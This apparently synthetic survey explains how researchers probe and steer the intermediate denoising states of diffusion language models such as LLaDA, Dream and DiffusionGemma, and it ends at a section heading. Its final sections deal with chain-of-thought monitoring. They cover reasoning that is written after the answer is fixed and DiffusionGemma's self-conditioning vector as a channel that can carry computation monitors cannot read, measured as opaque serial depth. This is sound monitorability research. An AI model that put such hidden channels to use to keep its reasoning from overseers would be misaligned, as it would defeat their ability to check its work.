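# Probing and steering the intermediate denoising states of diffusion language models

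## How a diffusion language model writes, and what can be read while it does

A diffusion language model is a neural network that writes text by starting from noise and refining a whole stretch of it over many passes. In some models the noise consists of placeholder symbols, and in others it consists of randomly drawn words. Between passes, some words are in place and others are still noise, and the network has computed a large set of internal vectors to make its latest guesses. The language models behind most chatbots have no close counterpart to these intermediate denoising states, because they write each word once and go on to the next. Researchers probe the states by training a small classifier to read information from the vectors, such as whether the answer will turn out correct. They steer the model by changing the vectors while it writes and observing how the text changes. Most of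 this work dates from August 2025 onward and concerns open models with 7 to 26 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

### From left-to-right writing to masked diffusion

An ordinary language model is autoregressive. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a text of L tokens the probability

p(x) = p(x¹) · p(x² | x¹) · … · p(xᴸ | x¹, …, xᴸ⁻¹)

Each factor is one prediction of a token from the tokens before it. The program writes by picking a token from the predicted distribution, appending it and running the model again, so a 256-token answer takes 256 passes. The network is a transformer, in which positions exchange information through an operation called attention. A causal mask blocks information flowing from later tokens to earlier ones, so a token's internal vectors don't change once computed. Software can store and reuse them for the rest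 of the answer.

Masked diffusion does away with the fixed order and trains the model on damaged text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the damage as a forward process. Take a clean text x₀ and draw a noise level t at random between 0 and 1. Then go through the tokens one by one and replace each with a mask symbol with probability t, leaving it alone with probability 1 − t. At t = 0.3 roughly three tokens in ten are missing. At t = 1 the whole text is gone. The network receives the damaged text xₜ and outputs, for all masked positions at once, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training minimises

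L(θ) = −E [ (1/t) · Σ log pθ(x₀ⁱ | xₜ) ]

where the sum runs over the masked positions i only, θ stands for the network's parameters, and E is the average over texts, noise levels and random maskings. The quantity inside the sum is the usual cross-entropy: the penalty is small where the network gave the true token a high probability and large where it did not.

The factor 1/t compensates for the smaller number of masked tokens at low noise levels. A text damaged at t = 0.1 has about a tenth of its tokens masked, so it adds about a tenth as many terms to the sum as a fully masked text does. Dividing by t gives each masked token the most weight when almost all of the surrounding text is intact. With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so lowering it trains a proper generative model. Older masked language models such as BERT mask a fixed share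 of the tokens, and their loss does not provide this bound.

The network does not receive the noise level t as an input. Nie and colleagues explain that it does not need t because, in a masked diffusion model, the ideal prediction for a masked token depends only on the visible tokens. The network could still, in principle, estimate t by counting the masks.

### The generation loop

Generation reverses the masking process. The program appends a chosen number of mask symbols to the user's prompt, which sets the length of the response, and fixes a number of steps N. Each denoising step moves from noise level t to a lower level s = t − 1/N. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits this step into a prediction and a remasking. In the prediction, one full pass of the network produces a guess for every masked position. In the remasking, the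 program keeps some of the guesses and turns the others back into masks. On average, it remasks a share s/t of the guesses. With N = 4, the shares are three quarters, two thirds, one half and zero, so on average a quarter of the response becomes permanent at each step.

The model discards most of its guesses at each step because it computes a separate distribution for each position, so the choice at one position can't depend on the choice made at another in the same pass. If a two-token answer could be "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles", filling both gaps at once can produce "San Angeles". If the model keeps only "San", the next pass takes it into account when predicting the second token. More steps therefore tend to give better text, and Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, rose as the number of steps approached the number of tokens.

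The remasking rule determines which guesses to keep. The theory behind the loss calls for a random choice, but Nie and colleagues also tried low-confidence remasking, which remasks the guesses with the lowest predicted probability. On GSM8K, this raised their base model's accuracy from 52.3% to 64.7% but lowered the instruction-tuned version's from 72.0% to 12.9%. Accuracy fell because the researchers had padded short responses in the tuning data with end-of-sequence tokens to make all responses equal in length, and the model learned to predict these tokens with great confidence. Low-confidence remasking therefore fills the response with them.

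Block decoding fixes this problem. The program divides the response into consecutive blocks and completes each one, using the loop above, before starting the next. Nie and colleagues used a 512-token response, 32-token blocks and 256 steps in all, which gives 16 blocks with 16 steps each and two new tokens per step. Low-confidence remasking inside such blocks brought the instruction-tuned model to 73.8%. The decoding method also affects which text a finding about "the middle of denoising" refers to. Halfway through a run under random remasking, half the tokens are filled in, scattered over the whole response, whereas with blocks the first half is complete and the second half is still blank.

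In a toy example of the loop, the question is "Ann has 3 pens and buys 4 more. How many pens has she?", and the response has four masked positions. The program uses low-confidence remasking and four steps, so it keeps one token per step. Each cell gives the model's top guess and its confidence. The figures are illustrative.

| Step | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
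| 1 | She, 0.81 | has, 0.77 | 4, 0.34 | pens, 0.92 | pens |
| 2 | She, 0.88 | has, 0.85 | 7, 0.46 | fixed | She |
| 3 | fixed | has, 0.97 | 7, 0.71 | fixed | has |
| 4 | fixed | fixed | 7, 0.93 | fixed | 7 |

The number enters the text last, at step 4, but it has been the top guess since step 2, so someone who looked only at the visible text would date the answer two steps too late. Under random remasking, the program might have kept the guess at position 3 in step 1. The response would then have contained a wrong "4" from that step on, because a token that has replaced a mask can't be changed. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* gives this restriction as the reason the company's own model uses another kind of noise.

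### The models

Most of the evidence comes from three open models. One is LLaDA-8B, which Nie and colleagues at Renmin University of China and Ant Group trained from scratch as a diffusion model on 2.3 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs, masking only the responses. It has 32 layers and no causal mask, and it represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Its scores are close to those of LLaMA3 8B, an autoregressive model of the same size.

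Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, instead started with a trained autoregressive model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it further with the masked diffusion loss on 580 billion tokens. Dream scores a little lower than Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (69.5 against 71.9), but far higher on Sudoku puzzles (81.0 against 21.0). In an autoregressive model, the vector at position i is used to predict the token at position i + 1. Dream keeps this shift, so its guess for a masked position comes from the vector one place to the left, whereas LLaDA's comes from the vector at the masked position itself.

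DiffusionGemma is the largest of the three and differs most from the scheme above. The DiffusionGemma Team at Google DeepMind (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026) adapted it from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of them active for each token. DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases, and each canvas starts as random tokens from the vocabulary. Since no symbol marks which tokens are noise, the training loss covers every position of the canvas, and it has no 1/t weight.

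The sampler for DiffusionGemma ranks positions by entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads over different tokens. Starting from the most certain position, it accepts tokens until their entropies add up to a small limit, then replaces all other positions with new random tokens. An accepted token can still change at a later step until its canvas is finished. The sampler allows up to 48 steps per canvas but stops early when the average entropy is very low and the top guesses are the same for two steps in a row, which happens after about 12 steps on average. This lets the model generate about 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 processor.

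Speed is also the selling point of the diffusion models now in commercial use. Inception released Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it writes 1,068 tokens per second and matches or beats small fast models such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The earlier Mercury 2 had thousands of developers and dozens of enterprises as customers, according to Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*. Ant released LLaDA2.2, a successor to LLaDA that can edit its text while it acts as an agent, on 27 July 2026, as Yicai reported in *蚂蚁正式发布LLaDA2.2* (2026). Researchers have also renewed work on continuous diffusion, which adds noise to token vectors and works with the tokens themselves only at the end. Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *Nemotron-Labs-Sigma*, present two such models from NVIDIA, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Mercury's paid interface returns only text,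 so outsiders cannot inspect its internal vectors, and research on intermediate states still relies on open models.

### The grid of layers, positions and steps

A transformer keeps one vector at each position, called the residual stream, which at first represents only the token there. Each layer computes an update from this vector and the vectors at other positions, then adds the update to the vector. A model with 32 layers has 33 states per position, counting the one before the first layer.

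For an autoregressive model, two coordinates are enough to name a vector: the layer and the position. One pass over 256 tokens gives 33 × 256 = 8,448 vectors. A diffusion model computes all of them again at every denoising step, which adds a third coordinate. With a response of 256 tokens and 128 steps the count is

33 × 256 × 128 = 1,081,344

or about 1.08 million vectors for a single answer. At LLaDA's width that is 4.4 billion numbers, and the figure leaves out the prompt, whose vectors LLaDA also computes anew at every step. Each study discussed in the following sections picks out some part of this grid to read or to alter, and differences in that choice account for some of the differences in results.

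The third coordinate, the denoising step, adds less than 128 times as much information, because only a few tokens change between one step and the next, and the vectors change little with them. Li and colleagues mention a family of acceleration methods that reuse old vectors because they are so similar. Even a million vectors from one answer give a probe only one answer to learn from, and a sound test has to keep all steps of an answer in either the training data or the test data. DiffusionGemma's grid is also much smaller than LLaDA's, with 3,072 vectors per layer (twelve steps on a canvas of 256 tokens) against 32,768 in the example above.

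Because LLaDA has no causal mask, a token's vector can carry information about tokens that come after it. Even the vector of the first token can carry information about the question, the response tokens already in place and the number of masks remaining. So can the vectors at masked positions, although every masked position holds the same symbol. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, trained probes to estimate from a single vector what share of the response was already unmasked. The probes worked on both masked and unmasked positions, and slightly better on the masked ones.

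A diffusion model is convenient to probe because almost any position will do. This also makes the results harder to interpret, because success at one position is weak evidence that the information is specific to that position. In DiffusionGemma, information flows both ways only within the current canvas of 256 tokens. The model reads the prompt and all finished canvases with causal attention.

### Tools for reading and for intervening

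A linear probe is the simplest reading tool. The researcher records a vector h at a chosen layer, position and step for many examples, labels each example (answer correct or not, say) and fits

ŷ = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself stays frozen. Because a weighted sum can do so little on its own, a good score means that the information lies in the vector in a fairly direct form. Some studies, Rulli and colleagues' among them, use small neural networks as probes instead; these can find more, and it is then less clear how much of the work the probe did. Neither kind can establish that the model makes any use of what the probe found.

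The logit lens needs no training. It takes the model's own output layer, which normally turns the last state of the residual stream into token probabilities, and applies it to an earlier state:

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here U is the output matrix, norm is the rescaling the model applies before U, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. At layer 32 of LLaDA, the formula returns the guess for the current step. At layer 16, it shows which tokens the vector points towards halfway through the network. In Dream, h comes from the position to the left because of the shift.

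To find a direction that stands for some property, the usual method is the difference in means. Collect vectors from examples with the property (group A) and without it (group B), average each group and subtract:

d = mean(h in A) − mean(h in B)

Whatever the groups have in common cancels out, but d also contains unintended differences between them, such as when the examples in A are longer or written in another style. Harmful and harmless requests are a common pair of groups. Rulli and colleagues grouped vectors by how far denoising had progressed.

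Such a direction is a hypothesis about the model, and an intervention tests it. The first option is to add the direction to the residual stream while the model writes:

h′ = h + α · d

The number α sets the strength. Too small a value does nothing and too large a value ruins the text, so studies usually try a range. In a diffusion model one must also decide where on the grid to add it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, write this choice into the formula:

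X′ = X + α · m · s · vᵀ

X holds the vectors of all positions at one layer and one step. The direction v comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, and m is a scale specific to the example. The new term s is a column of ones and zeros that switches the intervention on or off at each position. Wang and colleagues compare setting s to one at every position with setting it to one only at positions that are still masked. They repeat the intervention at every denoising step.

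The other intervention removes a direction. With d̂ for d scaled to length 1, projecting it out means

h′ = h − (h · d̂) · d̂

The product h · d̂ measures how far h extends along d̂. The formula subtracts that component and leaves everything at right angles to d̂ unchanged. If a behaviour then disappears, the model depended on the direction for it, at least at the layers and steps where the component was removed. A large enough push in any direction can change the output, so it is useful to compare against random vectors of the same length, as Rulli and colleagues did for their steering.

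How long an intervention lasts depends on what the model passes from one step to the next. LLaDA and Dream pass on only the text. The program discards a step's vectors after choosing which tokens to keep, so a direction added at one step can influence later steps only through the tokens it helped to select. The number of response positions open to that influence falls from all of them at the first step to a few near the end. DiffusionGemma also uses self-conditioning, which feeds each step's predictions into the next step as vectors, so a change can persist even where no visible token differs.

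## When the answer settles during denoising

In the toy example about Ann's pens, 7 was the model's top guess two steps before it entered the text. In August 2025, Li and colleagues measured how common this is. They ran LLaDA-8B on GSM8K and MMLU and read the top guess at every position, masked or not, at each denoising step. For each question, they recorded the first step at which these guesses matched the tokens of the correct answer, as a percentage of all steps. They call the pattern they found "early answer convergence."

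On GSM8K, when the answer settled depended heavily on the remasking rule. All responses were 256 tokens long. Low-confidence remasking used blocks of 32 tokens, while random remasking used a single block for the whole response.

| Decoding on GSM8K | Matched by 25% of the steps | Matched by 50% of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence remasking | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-confidence remasking, suffix "Answer:" | 59.7% | 75.8% |
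| Random remasking | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The suffix fixes the answer's position in advance. Without it, the final number has no fixed position until the model has roughly settled the length of its reasoning. Some matches may therefore come late because the answer's position was still unsettled, even if the model could already compute the answer. The suffix may also lead the model to answer more directly, with less reasoning. Both effects would make the first match earlier, and the figures can't separate them. Under random remasking, the share matched by a quarter of the steps was already 88.5% without the suffix, and the suffix raised it to 94.6%.

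### What the 97% counts

The paper's summary gives only the most striking figures: up to 97% of GSM8K questions and 99% of MMLU questions were decoded correctly with half the steps. Both figures come from random remasking. Li and colleagues counted only questions for which the finished response contained the correct answer, so the percentages exclude questions on which the model reached the correct answer during denoising and then lost it.

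The size of the selected group depends on the accuracy of random remasking, which is usually the worse rule when decoding is done in blocks. In a separate GSM8K comparison by Li and colleagues, random remasking scored 63.8% and low-confidence remasking scored 71.3%. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which trains a small network to choose the positions to unmask, reports results for both rules with 256-token responses and 256 steps.

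| Block length | Random remasking | Low-confidence remasking |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| 256 (no blocks) | 51.6% | 33.6% |

The second row has the same response and block length as the random-remasking run that produced the 97.2% figure. If accuracy in that run was also about 52%, the model had found and kept the right answer by the halfway point on roughly half of all questions. If accuracy was instead 72.0%, which Nie and colleagues measured for random remasking on 512-token responses, the share would be about 70%. For low-confidence remasking in blocks, the share is about 19% (24.2% of an accuracy of 77.1%).

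Part of the early matching also follows from the decoding procedure. Under random remasking, each position has an even chance of being filled by the halfway point, and LLaDA can't change a filled token. Among questions that end with a correct one-token answer, about half would match by then even if the model couldn't predict the answer before filling its position, and about a quarter would match by the first quarter of the steps. The measured 88.5% is far above that baseline, so the model does form correct guesses early. The 24.2% for low-confidence remasking is harder to interpret because, halfway through a run with blocks, the first 128 tokens are complete and may already contain the answer if the solution is short.

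A first match may not last either. If the guess is right at step 40, changes at step 60 and becomes right again at step 200, the measure records step 40. This weakens the MMLU figure in particular, since those questions have only four options and a guess that keeps changing will soon be right by chance. There is some evidence that correct guesses are stable. In one GSM8K problem that Li and colleagues traced, the correct tokens became the top guess at step 119, or at step 88 with the suffix, and stayed there. They also report that answer tokens generally changed less often than the reasoning tokens around them.

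Running fewer denoising steps is a more practical test, though of a slightly different question. For 256-token responses, Li and colleagues found that halving the steps from 256 to 128 lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score only from 77.1% to 76.2%, but using 64 steps lowered it to 58.8%. The shorter runs still generate the whole response by writing more tokens per step, so they don't establish that the answer was available halfway through a full run.

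### Stopping when the answer looks certain

Li and colleagues turned early convergence into a stopping rule called Prophet. It uses logits, the raw scores behind the model's probabilities. At every step, the program takes the highest and second-highest logit at each position of the answer region A, subtracts one from the other and averages the differences:

ḡ = (1/|A|) · Σ (L⁽¹⁾ᵢ − L⁽²⁾ᵢ)

Here |A| is the number of positions in the region. If ḡ reaches a threshold, decoding ends and the program fills every remaining mask with the current top guess. The threshold is 7.5 in the first third of the run, 5.0 in the second and 2.5 in the last. A gap of g makes the top token eᵍ times as probable as the runner-up, so the thresholds correspond to ratios of about 1,800, 148 and 12. The rule is strictest early, when guesses are less reliable and stopping would skip the most work.

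Suppose the answer is "48", with one token per digit, and the run has 100 steps. The figures are illustrative.

| Step | Gap at first digit | Gap at second digit | Average | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 | continue |
| 40 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 | continue |
| 50 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.0 | stop and fill |

Prophet saves 50 steps here, a twofold speed-up. But the second digit is still uncertain at step 50, where a gap of 0.6 makes the top token only 1.8 times as probable as the runner-up. The average gap exceeds the threshold because the first digit is nearly certain. The program also fills in any missing reasoning tokens in the same pass without checking those positions, which risks mismatched tokens.

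In the tests by Li and colleagues, stopping early seldom lowered accuracy much, and the largest loss was 3.3 points. With LLaDA on GSM8K, Prophet stopped after about 160 of 256 steps (63%) on average, a 1.63-fold speed-up, and scored 77.9% against 77.1% for the full run. This average gives a more realistic idea of the savings than the headline figure does. Across all the tests, the speed-up ranged from 1.20-fold for LLaDA on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to 3.40-fold for Dream on Sudoku.

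Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026), in *Just on Time*, ran Prophet again with the same thresholds and found much larger losses.

| Model and test | Li and colleagues: change in score | Speed-up | Kohut and colleagues: change in score | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, GSM8K | −0.1 | 1.71 | −12.5 | 2.79 |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | +0.8 | 1.63 | −10.1 | 2.74 |
| Dream, MMLU | −1.5 | 2.47 | −8.0 | 1.40 |
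| LLaDA, MMLU | −0.1 | 2.34 | −4.0 | 2.08 |

On GSM8K, Dream fell from 81.1% to 68.6% and LLaDA from 74.5% to 64.4%. With a standard error of 1.1 points, these drops are too large to explain by chance. Judging by the speed-ups, the rule stopped after about 92 of 256 steps in the re-test, much earlier than in the original, which may help explain the drops. Kohut and colleagues don't mention an answer region when they describe Prophet. If their version averaged the gap over other positions too, easy tokens could have made it stop too soon. Kohut and colleagues were also testing Prophet as a rival to their own method. The MMLU runs are less comparable because the re-test allowed only three steps and Li and colleagues used 128-token responses.

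The paper's own method, JoT, fixes each token separately, once its probability is at least τ times the runner-up's. It lowers this threshold for positions close to text already in place. With τ = 90 on Dream, JoT gave a 5.54× speed-up, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.8%.

Kohut and colleagues also derive a limit on how often such an early decision would have changed. Consider the probability that the top two tokens hold between them. When the leader is at least τ times as probable, the runner-up's share of it is at most 1/(1 + τ). If the model's probabilities are correct given the text so far, this share has no predictable drift as more tokens appear. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and the chance that it ever climbs to one half is at most twice its present value:

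P(runner-up overtakes) ≤ 2 / (1 + τ)

For τ = 90, the limit is 2.2% per token, or up to 5.6 reversals in 256 tokens. The result assumes that the correct token is in the top two and that the model's confidence is accurate. Raising τ doesn't fix tokens on which the model is confidently wrong. Kohut and colleagues found such tokens at turning points in the reasoning, for example "× 2" instead of "/ 2", and full decoding made the same kinds of mistakes.

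Lowering τ to 10 did much more damage, reducing Dream's GSM8K score to 61.9%. Kohut and colleagues tracked the model's confidence over the run and found that high thresholds let it commit to obvious words at once but left a slower phase for the reasoning. Low thresholds cut that phase short. So most of a response can settle early while the answer still depends on a few tokens that settle later.

### Correct answers that disappear

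Li and colleagues left out questions with a wrong final answer, so their figures can't show how often the model loses a correct guess. *Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured this by reading the answer from LLaDA's complete set of guesses at every step. It compared the share of questions with a correct final answer to the share with a correct answer at at least one step.

| Test | 128 tokens: final | 128 tokens: at any step | 512 tokens: final | 512 tokens: at any step |
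|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5% | 80.5% | 78.2% | 80.3% |
| MATH500 | 27.4% | 40.2% | 35.8% | 47.2% |
| Countdown | 20.3% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 21.1% |

On GSM8K with 128 tokens, the model had the right answer at some step and then lost it on 12% of all questions. Wang and colleagues call this temporal oscillation. In one of their examples, the answer was 25 at step 55 and 2 at step 64, the last step. In such cases, the earlier answer is a guess at a position that is still masked. The model revises the guess as the surrounding text fills in, and eventually fixes a different token. With 512 tokens, this share falls to about 2% on GSM8K, so short responses may account for much of the problem there. On MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, it hardly changes.

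The any-step figure is generous because one lucky guess in 64 steps is enough, and picking out the right step requires knowing the answer. A fairer test is to try recovering the lost answers without that knowledge. Wang and colleagues did this by taking a weighted vote over the answers from all steps, with weights rising exponentially from 1 at the first step to about 137 at the last. This raised GSM8K accuracy with 128 tokens from 68.5% to 70.1%, recovering 1.6 of the 12 points. Equal weights lowered it to 68.0%. Most of the lost answers had evidently appeared at too few steps, or too early, to win the vote.

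The stability of an answer during denoising is still a useful signal of whether it is correct. Wang and colleagues grouped the answers from all steps by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, which is zero if the answer never changes and higher if the model moves between more answers. Entropy was lower on average for questions the model got right. They then trained LLaDA with low entropy as the only reward, without using the correct answers. Accuracy on Countdown rose by 24.7 points on average over three response lengths, but accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. A reward for consistency can't by itself distinguish correct answers from mistakes that the model settles on quickly.

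*MDPO* (He, Renz et al., 2025) independently found the same effect and named it over-denoising. With 512-token responses, 256 steps and no blocks, LLaDA's final answers were right on 18.2% of MATH-500 questions. On another 9.8%, the model had a correct answer at some step but not at the end. On Countdown, the figures were 38.7% and 6.2%. Correct answers typically lasted only a few steps and often came and went several times. Without blocks, they were most common very early in the run and seldom returned after fading.

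He and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. Training masks tokens at random, but during generation the model's own confidence determines which tokens are visible, so the model has to work from partly finished texts unlike those it was trained on. The settings also matter. With blocks of 128 tokens, the same model scored 39.4% on MATH-500, more than twice as much. LLaDA's tendency to fill unblocked responses with padding probably contributes to the early burst and the decline after it. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect at a block length of 128, where stopping early with Prophet raised GSM8K accuracy from 33.1% to 52.2%.

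If correct answers are lost to mistaken tokens that the model can't change, letting it revise tokens should help. He and colleagues tried this with a rule that remasks the tokens whose highest confidence so far is lowest, including tokens already filled in. Accuracy rose from 39.4% to 40.8% on MATH-500 with blocks and 256 steps, and from 38.7% to 45.7% on Countdown without blocks. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares three other methods of this type with a simple rule that keeps every token above a confidence threshold. At a block length of 32, none of the three gave a meaningful improvement, and all took more time. They helped more at a block length of 128, but WINO, the method the paper singles out for comparison, still did worse there than the simple rule did at 32. Revising tokens seems mainly to repair damage that smaller blocks avoid.

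### Why the answer often comes late

A solution to a word problem usually ends with its answer, so a model that writes from left to right adds the answer late, even when it could have produced it earlier. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, found that LLaDA mostly writes from left to right, with reversals of only one or two tokens, even when it is free to fill positions in any order. They attribute this to LLaDA filling a set number of positions per step and choosing the tokens with the highest probability, which tend to be the ones right after the text already in place. Dream selects tokens by entropy and jumps ahead more often. In one of their traces, at step 16 of 1,024, Dream had placed the word "Park" at the end of a phrase whose middle was still masked.

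This habit can't account for all the late answers. Guo and Tan worked mainly with the base model, before instruction tuning, and support the claim with example traces, not a count. *Learning Unmasking Policies* reports nearly the opposite for the instruction-tuned LLaDA without blocks. When the decoding program keeps high-confidence tokens, that model often writes from right to left, starting with the padding. In the GSM8K runs by Li and colleagues, low-confidence remasking worked through blocks of 32 tokens in order, so the program imposed a left-to-right order regardless of the order the model would otherwise have followed. The 24.2% therefore reflects the blocks at least as much as any habit of LLaDA's.

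Li and colleagues also recorded guesses at masked positions. These could in principle be right long before their block was decoded, but most were not. Decoding order explains this only indirectly, because a guess about the final number relies on the visible text, and in a left-to-right run the end of the reasoning is still missing. The large effect of the suffix suggests that uncertainty about the answer's position matters too. The figures for random remasking come from runs that differ in both the remasking rule and the block length, so they can't isolate the effect of order.

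Waiting also seems to improve accuracy. When *Learning Unmasking Policies* trained its small network to use very few steps, the network learned to slow down in the last block and usually filled in the numerical answer last. It reached about 38% on GSM8K, compared with about 18% for a confidence threshold at similar speed. Without blocks, the best network trained from scratch reached 61.8%. Another network, whose training included examples of block decoding, learned to write from left to right and reached 77.2%.

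### Reasoning as an afterthought

A diffusion model can settle its answer first and then fill in reasoning that fits, whereas an autoregressive model writes its reasoning first and can draw on it when answering. LLaDA's early guesses are consistent with this but don't establish that it happens, because the model may already be using a rough draft of the reasoning when it guesses. A clearer case comes from He et al., who trained LLaDA further by rewarding correct answers at intermediate as well as final steps. On Countdown, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave direct answers in fewer than ten steps. Its accuracy without blocks rose from 38.7% to 71.1%, so written reasoning was not necessary for these puzzles.

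In August 2026, researchers tested the idea more directly on DiffusionGemma. They defined the commitment time as the denoising step after which the answer's tokens no longer change, and took the median over five runs. Their problems included trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic and problems with several dependent steps. Three language models rated the difficulty of each problem, given only the question and its correct answer.

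To test whether an answer depended on the written reasoning, the researchers replaced some of the reasoning tokens with random ones and held the resulting text fixed at every step. They varied the share of random tokens and counted how often the answer flipped, compared with runs that held the original reasoning fixed. This comparison matters because holding text fixed itself interferes with the model.

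Problems with later commitment times were also harder, and their answers flipped more often. The researchers compared the entropy of predictions at the answer and reasoning positions. Answers that were insensitive to random tokens settled before the reasoning did, while sensitive answers stayed uncertain until the reasoning had settled. It therefore seems that much of DiffusionGemma's reasoning on easy problems is filled in after the answer is settled, and that answers to hard problems settle only after the reasoning.

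If the answer to an easy problem stays the same when random tokens replace the written reasoning, the model can do without that reasoning, but it may still have used it in the normal run. If the answer settles before the reasoning reaches its final wording, that wording can't have produced the answer. Earlier drafts of the reasoning still could have, since every position can draw on the current canvas and on predictions from the previous step.

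On hard problems, random tokens may flip an answer because they remove a step it needs or because they disturb a prediction that was already uncertain. Either way, harder problems would have answers that settle later and flip more often, so a correlation between late settling and flips across problems can't show which explanation is right. A sharper test would be to replace a single intermediate result with a plausible wrong one and check whether the answer changes to match.

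The same researchers compared graduate-level science questions, poems and a task that asked for the reasoning in reverse order. They found that the order in which DiffusionGemma committed to its text broadly followed the logic of the task but leaned towards left to right. The lean may be left over from the model's autoregressive origin, and it makes reasoning placed before an answer more likely to settle before it. Reading the reasoning to check how the model reached its answer is likely to be least informative on easy questions, where the answer may have settled first.

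## What DiffusionGemma passes from one denoising step to the next

Unlike LLaDA and Dream, DiffusionGemma passes a vector for each position from one denoising step to the next. That vector could carry reasoning that never appears as text at any step. Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined this possibility in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (June 2026), and other researchers followed up in August.

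### The self-conditioning vector

Because the sampler overwrites every position it does not accept, most early guesses leave no trace in the text. Self-conditioning preserves them in another form. Engels and colleagues write the passed matrix as

S = softmax(ℓ / τ) · W

where ℓ holds the logits, τ is a temperature and W is the embedding matrix, which stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. S has one row for each position.

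The softmax makes each row of S an average of token embeddings, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If the prediction at some position is 70% "Paris" and 30% "Lyon", the row is 0.7 times the embedding of "Paris" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "Lyon". Because every row must be an average of this kind and the most likely tokens dominate it, the row is pulled towards the embeddings of tokens that a person can read. The temperature strengthens this effect, since it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the 48 permitted steps and dividing the logits by it widens the gaps between them. A token three times as probable as another becomes about 4 times as probable at τ = 0.8 and about 16 times at τ = 0.4.

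At the next step, a network with 7.8 million parameters transforms S, and the model adds the result to the embeddings of the canvas tokens. S is zero at the first step of each canvas.

Even so, S can hold far more information than the text. Choosing one token out of 262,000 takes 18 bits. Each row of S is as long as a token's embedding, which has about 2,800 numbers, based on the 740 million embedding parameters listed in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*.

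The model relies on this channel. In *One Block Ahead*, Shen, Ku and colleagues (2026) found that in ordinary decoding the sampler accepts only 5.4% of positions on the first pass over a canvas. The guesses from that pass for all other positions survive only in S. They also changed the decoder to start on the next canvas while still finishing the current one. They then varied what the next canvas kept from these early passes and estimated how many later passes each early pass saved.

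| Kept from the early passes | Later passes saved per early pass |
|---|---|
| Tokens, vectors and position in the temperature schedule | 0.54 |
| Tokens and vectors | 0.41 |
| Vectors alone | 0.32 |
| Tokens alone | 0.25 |
| Tokens alone, with self-conditioning off during the early passes | 0.02 |

The vectors alone helped more than the tokens alone, and without self-conditioning the early passes achieved almost nothing. Switching off self-conditioning removes information, but it also puts the network in an unfamiliar situation, because DiffusionGemma learned to finish in few steps with the vector available. This may explain part of why the early passes achieved so little.

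### Opaque serial depth

Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. An autoregressive transformer can do only a limited number of computations in sequence before it writes a token, so a long train of reasoning has to pass through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that contains no readable state.

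To compute it, they treat the whole process, including the sampling and every repeated pass, as one circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. They mark the readable points, such as written tokens, and look for the longest path from one to the next. Operations that run in parallel don't add to the length. For example, a neuron with four inputs takes one step to multiply the inputs by their weights, two to add the products in pairs and one to apply its activation function, so its depth is four.

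Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds. Engels and colleagues used an automatic calculator and assumed a context of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if S is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
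| DiffusionGemma, if S is unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The ratio is 23,571 / 21,235 = 1.1 if S is readable, because the opaque chain then ends after one denoising step. It is 608,016 / 21,235 = 28.6 if S is unreadable and the chain runs through all 48 steps. The sampler usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the usual ratio for an unreadable S is roughly 8 to 10, interpolating between the two figures.

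These ratios are approximate because the calculator counts a sorting operation that both models perform only for efficiency, which inflates every depth in the table. The formulas that Engels and colleagues derived by hand omit the sort and put the unreadable case at about 48 times the depth of Gemma 4, or roughly one Gemma 4 depth per denoising step.

The measure can't determine whether S is readable, because its user has to decide that first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest looking at how the model was trained. Text diffusion models usually train on single denoising steps, which encourages each step's output to resemble human text. Training through several steps at once would also favour intermediate outputs that help later steps, whether or not people can read them. DiffusionGemma only partly fits the single-step description, because Google DeepMind followed the denoising training with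 a stage that rewarded good responses and trained the model to need fewer steps. The argument from training therefore needs to be checked on the model itself.

### Cutting the vector down to a few tokens

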